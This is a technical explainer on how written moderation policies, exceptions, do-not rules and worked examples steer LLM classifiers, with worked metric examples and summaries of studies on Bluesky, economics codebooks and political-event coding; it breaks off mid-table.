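# Prompt-based policy steering of LLM classifiers: how exceptions, constraints and worked examples change what a model flags

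## What is a prompt-steered classifier, and how are its decisions measured?

A prompt-steered classifier is a language model that sorts texts or images according to rules written in plain language. These rules, called the policy, define what the classifier should flag as a violation and what it should allow. An operator puts the policy and one item, such as a forum post, into the prompt (the model's input text), and the model outputs a verdict. Online platforms use such classifiers to moderate posts. AI companies use them to screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply, and social scientists use them to sort documents, often with a manual first written for human coders.

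Because the rules are ordinary prose, changing them takes no programming. A forum that wants to stop flagging people who report abuse can add one sentence to its policy, but the model may not act on it. The model already has some notion of harassment from its training, and Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) point out in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* that this notion, the model's prior, need not match a user's definition. We therefore need to measure how far the written policy determines the model's decisions and which edits change them.

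### From policy and item to verdict

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, write the mechanism as a formula. The prompt joins three pieces of text: a task instruction, the policy and the content. Given that prompt, the model assigns a probability to the answer "violation", and the classifier flags the item when

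probability(violation, given instruction + policy + content) ≥ τ

Here τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The operator sets it using items whose correct answers are known, choosing a lower value to miss fewer violations or a higher one to avoid wrong flags. When a policy writer edits the rules, only the middle piece of the prompt changes, and the model's parameters stay the same.

Some systems skip the threshold and use the model's written answer directly. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, gives an example policy with a single rule, against asking for credentials or secret keys. The policy goes in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the item to classify ("Send me the production API key") goes in the user's message. The model returns a 1 or a 0 with the name of the category, and an ordinary program then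 blocks or allows the request.

Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, meaning a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Its fuller prompt has four parts (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*): numbered categories with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe in each, a statement of whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the output format. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score.

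### The older way, and what a policy change costs

To train a conventional classifier, human annotators study the policy and label thousands of posts, and a learning algorithm then adjusts a model until it reproduces their labels. The model is not given the policy text. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common.

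A new policy then requires new labels. If the forum decides to allow quoted abuse, many labels on posts in which a victim repeats an insult become wrong, and somebody has to find and correct them before retraining. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) call such relabelling "often impractical". Liu and colleagues report that policy makers label a few hundred examples and spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. They say that going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

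Prompting reduces the need for labelled data but doesn't eliminate it. A large labelled dataset illustrates the policy many times over, so individual labelling mistakes have little effect, whereas a prompt has to convey every nuance in one text. Palla and colleagues note that developers often check whether a prompt does this by comparing the model's verdicts with human ones, which also requires labelled items, though far fewer than training a classifier does. OpenAI reports that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives.

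### A short history

OpenAI publicised the method in August 2023 in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, which describes a loop in which policy experts label a small set of examples and GPT-4 labels the same set from the written policy, without seeing their answers. The experts look at the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, clarify the policy and run the model again. The company said this cut the time needed from "months to hours". Palla and colleagues named the approach "policy-as-prompt" in February 2025. By then Llama Guard already let users replace its categories with their own, and models designed for arbitrary rules soon followed. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a family of them. It cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, a problem that no standard list of harms covers. OpenAI's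 gpt-oss-safeguard, released a month later, takes a policy and an item and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) introduced a small open model that December and described the change as "turning an ML task into a policy writing task". They compared eleven existing systems and counted only three designed to accept a policy as input. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for six kinds of risk, each formatted as a prompt. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) presents a model that takes a list of policies with each request and gives a verdict on each policy. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) grant that editing a sentence is easier than retraining a model, but argue that a prompt cannot guarantee behaviour, partly because the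 model developer's instructions rank above the forum's policy.

### One rule in four versions

An imaginary forum has a rule against harassment, and a user posts, "He called me a worthless idiot. Can a moderator step in?" The forum could write its rule in any of these ways.

| Version | Text of the policy | Correct verdict on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | "Flag harassment." | Left open |
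| Definition | "Flag harassment. A post is harassment if it contains insulting or demeaning words aimed at a person." | Flag |
| Exception | The definition, plus: "Allow posts that quote abuse in order to report it or ask for help." | Allow |
| Worked examples | The definition and the exception, plus two solved cases: "You're trash, log off" (flag) and "She keeps calling me trash, please help" (allow) | Allow |

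If the policy gives only a name, the model has to rely on its prior. It might allow the post as a plea for help or flag it for the words "worthless idiot", and neither verdict would contradict the policy. Under a literal reading of the definition, the post should be flagged because it contains an insult aimed at a person, even though flagging it is bad for the forum. With the exception added, the correct verdict is to allow the post. The two worked examples don't change that verdict, but they show how the exception applies. Since one of them closely resembles the post, a model could now reach the correct verdict from the resemblance and ignore the rule.

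Policies treat quoted abuse differently. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) offer a sample hate speech policy with a separate category for text that recounts hateful words but is not itself hateful. They rank this category as the mildest form of hate text, so a platform still has to decide whether to remove it.

Researchers call prompting without worked examples "zero-shot" and prompting with them "few-shot", but they use "zero-shot" for different kinds of prompts. Casanova and colleagues use it only for prompts that name the task and add nothing else, while Inan and colleagues also use it for prompts that describe each category. A gain "over zero-shot" can therefore include the effect of adding a definition in one paper but not in another.

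### Counting flags

Suppose the forum tests two versions of its policy on 1,000 posts. Its moderators, who apply the exception whether or not the prompt mentions it, find that 30 of the posts break the rule. With version A, which contains only the definition, the model flags 80 posts, 24 of them correctly. With version B, which adds the exception, the model flags 40 of those 80 posts, 22 of them correctly, and no others.

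The flag rate is the share of all posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are right. The last column of the table is for a program that never flags anything.

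| Measure | Version A | Version B | No flags at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision | 24/80 = 0.30 | 22/40 = 0.55 | undefined |
| Recall | 24/30 = 0.80 | 22/30 = 0.73 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 97.4% | 97.0% |

The edit halves the number of flags that moderators have to review, but it also misses two more violations. The two versions still give the same verdict on 96% of posts, because most posts are not borderline. One paper could therefore report 96% agreement and another half as many flags, and both could be describing the same edit. Accuracy is even less informative here. Because 97% of the posts are harmless, a program that never flags anything is more accurate than version A and comes within half a percentage point of version B.

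The mix of violating and harmless posts in a test matters as much as the choice of measure. In an early experiment, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, prompted GPT-3.5 with the rules of 95 Reddit communities and had it judge 1,000 comments from each, exactly half of which human moderators had removed. The median community had an accuracy of 64%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that 87% of all errors were violations the model missed. The precision is high largely because half the comments were violations. A classifier with those median figures wrongly flags about 8% of harmless comments. With the same error rates on the invented forum, where 30 of 1,000 posts are violations, it would correctly flag about 12 posts and wrongly flag about 79, a precision of 13%. The moderators' decisions also date from 2016 and 2017, while the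 researchers collected the rules later, so some of the "errors" may reflect rule changes.

Evaluating a classifier fully takes more than one kind of sample. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses four kinds of post from the social network Bluesky. Random posts test how well a model finds harm at its natural frequency. Posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled provide known cases, and unlabelled posts that closely resemble them may contain harm that the service missed. Posts from verified organisations rarely contain harm, so they help identify wrong flags.

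### Rescued and corrupted verdicts

A change of prompt can improve the total score while making some verdicts worse. Casanova and colleagues therefore compare verdicts on the same items before and after the change. The rescue rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the change corrects, and the corruption rate is the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. Suppose Version A gets 938 verdicts right and 62 wrong, with 56 wrong flags and 6 missed violations. Version B removes 38 of the wrong flags, but it also removes 2 correct ones, perhaps on posts that presented an insult as a quotation, and it still misses the same 6 violations. Its rescue rate is 38/62, or 61%, and its corruption rate is 2/938, or 0.2%.

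Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, ties the two rates to accuracy with an identity. He derived it for language models that revise earlier answers, but it is pure bookkeeping and holds just as well for an edit to a policy. If p is the accuracy before the change, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × rescue rate − p × corruption rate

For the forum this gives 0.062 × 0.61 − 0.938 × 0.002, or 3.6 percentage points. Edits to a good classifier are risky because it has many more right verdicts to spoil than wrong ones to correct. At 93.8% accuracy there are about 15 right verdicts for every wrong one, so each point of corruption cancels about 15 points of rescue. An edit that spoiled 5% of the right verdicts would have to correct 76% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

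Accuracy before and after does not reveal the two rates, which can be found only from an item-by-item record. The forum's net gain of 36 right verdicts could come from 36 rescues and no corruptions, or from 62 rescues and 26 corruptions. Reitich finds the same problem in published results. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems, its score fell from 191 to 183, but it could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers.

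### Did the model read the policy?

A model can score well on all of these measures without using the policy. Most items, such as greetings and death threats, get the same verdict under any sensible rule, so the model can classify them correctly from its prior alone. An improvement after a policy edit is better evidence that the model uses the policy, but it is still ambiguous. The model given version B may have applied the exception, or the word "allow" may have made it more lenient in general.

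A policy pair is a more direct test. It consists of one item and two policies that require opposite verdicts, such as the forum post judged under the definition alone and then with the exception added. A model that relies only on its prior gives the same answer both times, so it is right once. Over a hundred pairs, its accuracy is 50%, which looks like partial success, but scoring by the pair shows that it gets none fully right, while coin tosses would get about 25.

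OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a similarly strict count, marking an item correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy supplied with it. The larger model scores 46.3%. Those policies need not conflict, so a model could get some items right from its prior alone. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies conflicting policies to the same image. Several of the comparison models recognised the risky content but still gave the same verdict under both policies.

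## How much does a more detailed policy change what is flagged?

Real moderation policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They then tested whether models flag different posts when the prompt includes more of Bluesky's policy.

### Four versions of Bluesky's policy

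The researchers built a test set, ModerationBench, from public posts made between March and December 2025. The posts fall into the four kinds described earlier, and the size of each group comes from the dataset's page, *ModerationBench*.

| Group | Posts | How the researchers chose them | Share that people judged violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | Drawn at random from all of Bluesky | 2.7% |
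| Moderated | 1,000 | Labelled by Bluesky's moderation service, spread evenly over nine categories | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | 988 | Unlabelled, but closest in meaning to the moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | 1,000 | Posted by verified organisations | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled most of their disagreements. No professional moderators took part. The researchers began with a pilot of 100 posts and wrote rules for borderline cases such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism. Agreement between the two labellers was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.81, and most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

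All four prompts define each of Bluesky's categories in one sentence, and the definitions total 242 words. For example, "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments that serve no constructive purpose. One prompt contains only these definitions, and the other three add a rationale, enforcement details or both. The rationale is Bluesky's Community Guidelines, which explain the principles behind its moderation in 1,574 words. The enforcement details explain how to apply each category in 1,198 words.

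The researchers had to reconstruct the details because Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules. They had the language model Claude Sonnet write policy points from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. For the categories that human moderators handle, they took phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The released prompt files, *ModerationPrompts*, use the same design, with the guidelines and the detailed rules each either included or left out.

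### Half the flags, nearly the same verdicts

Twelve models that can read text and images judged the posts. With only the category descriptions, they flagged far more of the random posts than the human labellers did. Adding the details lowered every model's flag rate. The researchers report that the details roughly halved flag rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale lowered the flag rate for most models but not for Gemma 3 or Mistral, and some models flagged slightly more with both the details and the rationale than with the details alone.

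The paper charts the results for each prompt and tabulates exact scores on the random posts for the full policy, which combines the descriptions, rationale and details. The flag rates for the four models follow from their precision and recall.

| Classifier | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
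| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.4% | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own service | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These scores depend on very few violating posts, probably 24. Every recall in the table matches a whole number out of 24 (0.67 is 16/24 and 0.58 is 14/24). A count of 24 also fits the human flag rate of 2.4% in the paper's appendix, which is slightly below the 2.7% for the whole group. A single post changes recall by about four percentage points, so small differences between models or prompts mean little.

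Detail mattered less in the other groups that contain violations. On the moderated posts, which are mostly clear violations, F1 was already high with the descriptions alone and reached 0.92 for all four models under the full policy. On the near-moderated posts, the details helped, but less than on the random posts.

Although the flag rates fell so much, most individual verdicts stayed the same. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under all four prompts on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. As with the invented forum, flag rates can fall this much without changing most verdicts because few posts are violations or borderline cases. Under the full policy, Gemma 4 flags about 38 posts in 1,000. If it flagged 76 with the descriptions alone, dropping half of those flags would change only 3.8% of its verdicts.

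The same arithmetic suggests that the details also remove some correct flags. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all violations. If the 38 dropped flags had all been wrong, Gemma 4's F1 would have risen by about 60%, from 0.32 to 0.52. A rise of 25% would mean that the model caught about 21 of the 24 violations with the shorter prompt and 16 with the full policy, so the longer text removed about 33 wrong flags and 5 correct ones. The starting figure of 76 flags is an assumption, but any of these four models that halved its flags while its F1 rose by a quarter or less must have lost some correct flags too. A forum that cares most about catching every violation might therefore prefer the shorter policy.

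The longer policy also costs more to run. Judging the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 cost $17 with the descriptions alone and $63 with the full policy, partly because the model's reasoning was longer.

### Scope or exceptions?

The experiment can't show which part of the details caused the drop in the total flagged. For the visual categories, the details mostly list what counts as a violation, such as visible underwear and sports bras under "sexual" and actors made up as corpses under "graphic", which should lead a model to flag more. For rudeness, threats and intolerance, the details are mostly exceptions, which should lead it to flag less. They allow crude language used for exaggeration, dark humour with no threatening intent, and harsh political criticism. Since the total fell, the exceptions look like the more probable cause, but no prompt contained them without the lists. Comparing the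 rationale with the details doesn't separate the effects of the lists and exceptions either, because the Community Guidelines contain their own exceptions for journalism, parody and combat sports.

The F1 gain is also harder to interpret because of how the researchers labelled the posts. Their written rules treated strong language with no target as safe, which is close to one of the exceptions in the details. A model that saw only the category descriptions therefore had to match labels based on an exception missing from its prompt. Part of the gain may come from giving the model a rule that the labellers already followed. This fairly tests whether a model can apply a platform's rules, but it doesn't show that longer policies improve a model's judgement in general.

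Majumdar and colleagues also looked for signs of which rules the models used. After each verdict on the moderated posts, they asked the model to explain its decision briefly and quote the policy passages that supported it. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. The figures for Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 were similar.

When two models disagreed about a post, they often cited different parts of the same policy. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 allowed it and cited the protection for vigorous debate. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition, while Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions.

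These citations don't prove what caused the verdicts. The models chose their quotations after deciding, and a 3,000-word policy contains something to support almost any decision. The uncited rules may still matter, since many cover subjects such as copyright or ban evasion, which would rarely come up in posts chosen from nine categories of harmful content. To find out whether a rule mattered, the researchers would have had to change or remove it and run the model again. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) uses this method to test models that code political events, making controlled changes to the codebook.

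### Three codebooks from economics

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) separates the parts of a policy more cleanly. The experiment varied how much of each of three codebooks from experimental economics went into the prompt. One is for classifying chat messages as promises or empty talk in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. The other two are for grading messages by level of strategic thinking, one in a voting game and the other in coordination games. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

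The shortest prompt described the categories in one line. The longest prompt without worked examples contained the codebook's full category instructions, its description of the game and, for the strategic tasks, the theory. The table gives accuracy with the short prompt, then with the long one.

| Model | Promises | Strategic levels, voting game | Strategic levels, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
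| GPT-5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

The long prompt did not significantly improve accuracy on promises, where the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained differences in accuracy. On the strategic tasks, the long prompt added between 16 and 34 percentage points, and in the voting game the category instructions alone accounted for 58% of the explained differences. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the contrast to what the models already know. "Promise" is an everyday word that a model already understands well enough, whereas strategic levels are a technical concept that it has probably seen much less often in training.

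The parts of a codebook can partly replace one another. In the voting game, when the prompt had only one-line instructions, adding the theory raised accuracy considerably. Adding only a description of the game raised it slightly at best and sometimes lowered it. The description became useful when the theory was also included, and together they made up for some of the missing instructions. When the prompt had full instructions, this background made little difference for the two larger models. The two smaller models did best with full instructions and little or no background.

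Worked examples also overlapped with the written rules. Adding examples to GPT-5.4's short prompt raised accuracy by 17 to 37 points, depending on the task. Adding the rest of the codebook then made no significant difference on promises or the voting game, but it raised accuracy by another 11.6 points on the coordination games, for which the codebook supplied only five examples. With the complete codebook, including examples, GPT-5.4 reached 82% to 88% accuracy on the three tasks. More reasoning did not replace the rules. Turning reasoning on with the short prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points.

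Çelebi and Penczynski also tested whether presentation mattered by putting the same text into five formats, ranging from headed bullet lists to unformatted prose. Across the four models, only 2 of 48 comparisons with the long prompt were significant, one a gain and the other a loss. With the short prompt, 12 were significant, again in both directions, and half of them were for the smallest model. Telling the model to act as an expert, with no other framing, never made a significant difference to the long prompts. A sentence naming the type of game helped GPT-5.4 by about three points in some comparisons.

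Expanding the codebooks by 50% to 275% with relevant explanation didn't significantly change the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the strongest model. Adding an equal amount of irrelevant text had no effect either. The Bluesky experiment didn't include this control, which suggests that a longer policy helps because of the information it adds rather than its length.

The setting was favourable, though, because the messages came from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary, and the codebooks were unusually thorough. The researchers also tested only on messages that both human annotators had classified the same way, which left out many of the hard cases where a detailed rule might matter most.

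### Policies drafted by a model

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects information to expand a one-sentence definition of a category into a policy. A language model writes web searches, extracts candidate rules from the results, discards weak or repeated ones, and sorts the rest into sections. After three rounds, the resulting policy goes into the prompt of a smaller model, which does the classifying.

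Compared with the one-sentence definition, the drafted policies raised mean F1 over five categories from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B on a set of texts that OpenAI released for testing moderation. The changes varied widely between categories. Qwen's score on harassment rose from 0.670 to 0.752, which accounts for about three quarters of its average gain. Its score on violence barely changed (0.782 to 0.784), and its score on hate fell slightly. For sexual content, where both models already scored above 0.9, the change was at most 0.01.

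More text could also lower scores. When Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's general-purpose research agent draft the policies from the same definitions, Qwen's mean F1 fell from 0.810 to 0.800. Llama's mean F1 rose to 0.776, but its score on sexual content dropped from 0.916 to 0.828.

A second experiment used advertisements and the policy of Taboola, an advertising company. The researchers had GPT-4o judge each advertisement, replacing one section of the policy and leaving the others unchanged. These are the F1 scores from single answers.

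| Section in the prompt | Misrepresentation | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One sentence | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Drafted from the web | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Written by experts | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

The drafted sections beat a single sentence in all four categories. They came close to the experts' version on exploitative advertisements but fell far short of it on finance claims, despite having about 160 finance rules (inferred from 489 clarity ratings by three content reviewers). The reviewers gave the top rating in about two thirds of cases, although they hardly agreed about which rules deserved it. According to Wu and colleagues, the finance category depends on compliance wording and disclaimer patterns specific to the company, which are hard to recover from the open web.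 A model can't apply these distinctions unless someone writes them down for it.

### When does extra detail fail?

Adding detail to the policy mostly removed flags in the Bluesky experiment, but it can also add them. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a case from another moderation system in which a user asks, "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" Without guidance, the model allows the question. The platform, however, treats rhetorical questions that cast doubt on the harm of a prohibited thing as a risk. When the system retrieves that rule and adds it to the prompt, the model flags the question, which matches the platform's label. The paper offers the case as an illustration and does not report how often this happens.

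Detail can also resolve ambiguities that confuse human readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 models classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same codebooks. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among the students and between them and the sufficiently capable models. The increased agreement among the students is evidence that the rule became clearer.

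A description may add little when a category's name already conveys its meaning. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested models on German answers about why people take part in surveys. Prompts that only named the task gave the worst results overall, but adding a description worsened classification for certain models and categories, including "fun", "no reason" and "help science". This happened more often with the open-source models than with GPT. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) compared a complete codebook with a condensed one and also reports that adding requirements to a prompt does not reliably improve performance.

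Extra rules can also be redundant when the prompt already contains worked examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) found that adding codebook text to prompts with examples did not significantly improve results on two datasets. For the larger of its two models, the added text significantly lowered test scores on both datasets.

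## Do models apply written exceptions and do-not rules?

Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, so policy teams write "black and white codes" and keep adding clauses for new edge cases. This is part of why moderation policies grow long. Many of the clauses narrow the main rule, and these help only if the reviewer, human or model, applies them to the posts they were written for and to no others.

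### Prohibitions, exceptions and do-not rules

Prohibitions, exceptions and do-not rules are easy to confuse because they all set limits. A prohibition bans users from posting certain content, and an exception allows some posts that the prohibition would otherwise ban. A do-not rule restricts what the classifier may do when it judges a post. The forum from the earlier examples might use all three.

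| Clause | Example | Post that tests it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "No threats." | "I'll break your arm." | Flag |
| Exception | "Allow threats that a user quotes in order to report them." | "He wrote 'I'll break your arm'. Please ban him." | Allow |
| Do-not rule | "Do not infer intent." | "Say hi to your sister for me." | Allow, even if it might be a veiled threat |

Some do-not rules are exceptions in different words. "Do not flag profanity alone" has the same effect as an exception for profanity with no target. "Do not infer intent" restricts the evidence the classifier may use rather than exempting a type of post, so it matters only when the verdict depends on a guess about the author's intent.

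An exception can also conflict with a do-not rule. The forum's harassment exception covers posts that quote abuse "in order to report it or ask for help", so it depends on the poster's purpose. That purpose is clear in "He called me a worthless idiot. Can a moderator step in?" If the user had posted only the first sentence, the classifier would have to infer the purpose, which the do-not rule forbids. The forum could avoid the conflict by basing the exception on something visible in the text, such as an explicit request for help.

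### How an exception can fail

With an exception in the policy, the classifier should flag a post if the main rule covers it and the exception doesn't. To apply the exception, a model has to connect the post with the main rule, notice the fact that makes the exception relevant, and let the exception prevail. The forum's post about the "worthless idiot" can go wrong at each step:

- The model may not connect the post with the harassment rule at all, perhaps because it looks like an ordinary request for help. It then allows the post, which is the right verdict for the wrong reason. The same model might also allow "You worthless idiot. Can a moderator step in?"
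- It may connect the post with the rule but miss the quotation, take the insult for the poster's own words and flag it.
- It may recognise the quotation and still flag the post, because the definition covers insulting words aimed at a person.

A model that overlooks the main rule will allow a post covered by an exception without applying the exception, which makes exceptions look more effective than they are. Suppose each of the three steps in applying an exception succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model then completes all three 73% of the time (0.9³), but it allows the post 83% of the time (0.1 + 0.9³), because it overlooks the main rule in the other 10% of cases. A fair test therefore needs to compare the policy with and without the exception, and to include posts that the exception doesn't cover.

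### A test with elephants

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) built such a test for political science, where a category's meaning often depends on what it excludes. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person, but the CAMEO coding scheme excludes them from its protest category. A model that relies on its everyday idea of a protest will misclassify these rallies under one of the two schemes.

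The test uses short summaries of violent incidents in Pakistan from the BFRS dataset and a codebook with 12 categories. Halterman and Keith added an irrelevant sentence to the text, "And we also support elephants", and a note to the codebook that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They tested all four combinations of original or altered text and original or altered codebook. The model should drop the otherwise correct label only when both the sentence and the note are present. Because elephants have nothing to do with political violence, the model's prior knowledge does not help it apply the exception.

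As with policy pairs, a text passes only if the model gets every combination right, and here there are four. The table shows three hypothetical models that always label the unaltered text correctly.

| Elephant in the text | Exclusion in the codebook | Correct answer | Model that ignores exclusions | Model that drops the label at any elephant | Model that drops the label at any exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
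| No | No | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| No | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Yes | Yes | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |

Each of these models would be 75% accurate without ever applying the rule, but none would pass the test.

Halterman and Keith ran it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chart the scores but don't tabulate them. They conclude that the models "perform poorly" and take this as evidence that the models don't follow the codebook's specific definitions. The journal version of *Codebook LLMs* (*Political Analysis*, 2026) keeps this conclusion. Both models are small and now more than two years old.

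The results also call for caution because a model can pass only on texts it already labels correctly, and Mistral was right on just 49% of the BFRS development set. The chart includes a baseline for the unaltered texts, but it doesn't break down the failures by combination, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to apply the exclusion or applied it too widely. The test might also confuse a careful human. People could disagree about whether a single sentence of support for elephants "discusses an elephant". The note also doesn't name a category to use instead, although real exclusions in the same codebook often do. For example, a clash between students and police is classed as a "violent political demonstration" rather than a riot.

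### Exclusions in real codebooks

The ordinary results on BFRS suggest that some exclusions are much easier for a model than others. The codebook excludes drone strikes from "assassination" and gives them their own category. Mistral identified all 43 drone assassinations, and 93% of the incidents it put in that category belonged there. It did worse with "attack on state", which covers only attacks by another country's armed forces. Mistral found 95% of these attacks, but only 60% of the roughly 300 incidents it put in the category belonged there. The word "drone" appears in the category's name and usually in the text, but to exclude a militant attack from "attack on state", the model has to work out who the attackers were and compare that with the definition. These scores come from the whole codebook, though, so they don't isolate the effect of any one clause.

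An early version of the paper, *Codebook LLMs* (2024), describes individual mistakes, including one in which Mistral labelled an incident as an attack on the state even though its explanation called the Taliban a "non-state entity". Mistral had apparently identified the fact that ruled out the label but did not use it. But such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its label, and in the paper's sample output, Mistral gives its label before its explanation.

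In another case, Mistral answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a political manifesto's call for more education funding, even though the codebook entry for welfare includes the sentence "This category excludes education." Halterman and Keith chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often models ignore exclusions. In their larger hand-checked samples, mistakes of meaning or reasoning affected 50% of 24 BFRS texts, 26% of 50 protest reports and 29% of 62 manifesto passages, but these figures aren't limited to ignored exclusions.

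Stronger models follow such codebooks better overall. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.74 with the full BFRS codebook in July 2024, compared with 0.54 for Mistral. Nakamura and colleagues found that sufficiently capable models agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other, even with the original detailed codebooks, while weaker models don't always reach that level. This makes it less likely that current models generally neglect exclusions, but high overall agreement could still hide failures on the few texts where an exclusion determines the correct label.

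Later studies have repeated other parts of Halterman and Keith's work. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* reuses their tests of category order and category names, but not the elephant test, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It does include real boundary rules, such as one that counts peacekeepers or observers sent to help as "aid" and not as "mobilize", the category for military moves short of force. Other rules separate promised actions from completed ones. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as threatening, staging one as protesting, and ending one as yielding.

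The researchers compared short definitions with an enriched codebook that added boundary rules, worked examples and guidance on telling whether an action was promised, carried out or stopped. Mean F1 over 15 categories rose from 0.574 to 0.633, and every model improved. The additions were tested together, so the rules may account for much of the gain or very little of it. An older system scored 0.824 on the same task. It compares the text with hand-written statements based on the codebook, then uses a decision tree to determine whether the action was promised, carried out or stopped. The tree fixes which condition takes priority, so no model has to work that out from a prompt, but specialists have to write a new tree when the categories change.

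*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* reassigns existing definitions to different category names. The paper notes that this does not test "new category boundaries", so it doesn't fill the gap either.

### Exemptions on a social network

A larger experiment comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, collected 50,000 public posts about relations between men and women. Twenty professional moderators sorted them into four levels, from safe to high-risk, according to how far they set the sexes against each other. The researchers then simulated a policy change that altered the labels of 10,000 posts while their content stayed the same. Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions for it:

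- Emotions without hostility, such as missing someone or regretting a lost relationship.
- Constructive views, such as encouraging men and women to solve problems together.
- Legal or safety education, provided that the post doesn't link it to real events or public controversies.
- Factual statements about one particular person, provided that the post doesn't generalise to a wider group.

Posts that meet an exemption move to a lower risk level. Lu and colleagues compared several classifiers under the old and new labels. The table gives precision and recall for mid-risk posts, in per cent, and mean recall across all four risk levels.

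| Method | Mid-risk, old policy | Mid-risk, new policy | Mean recall, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
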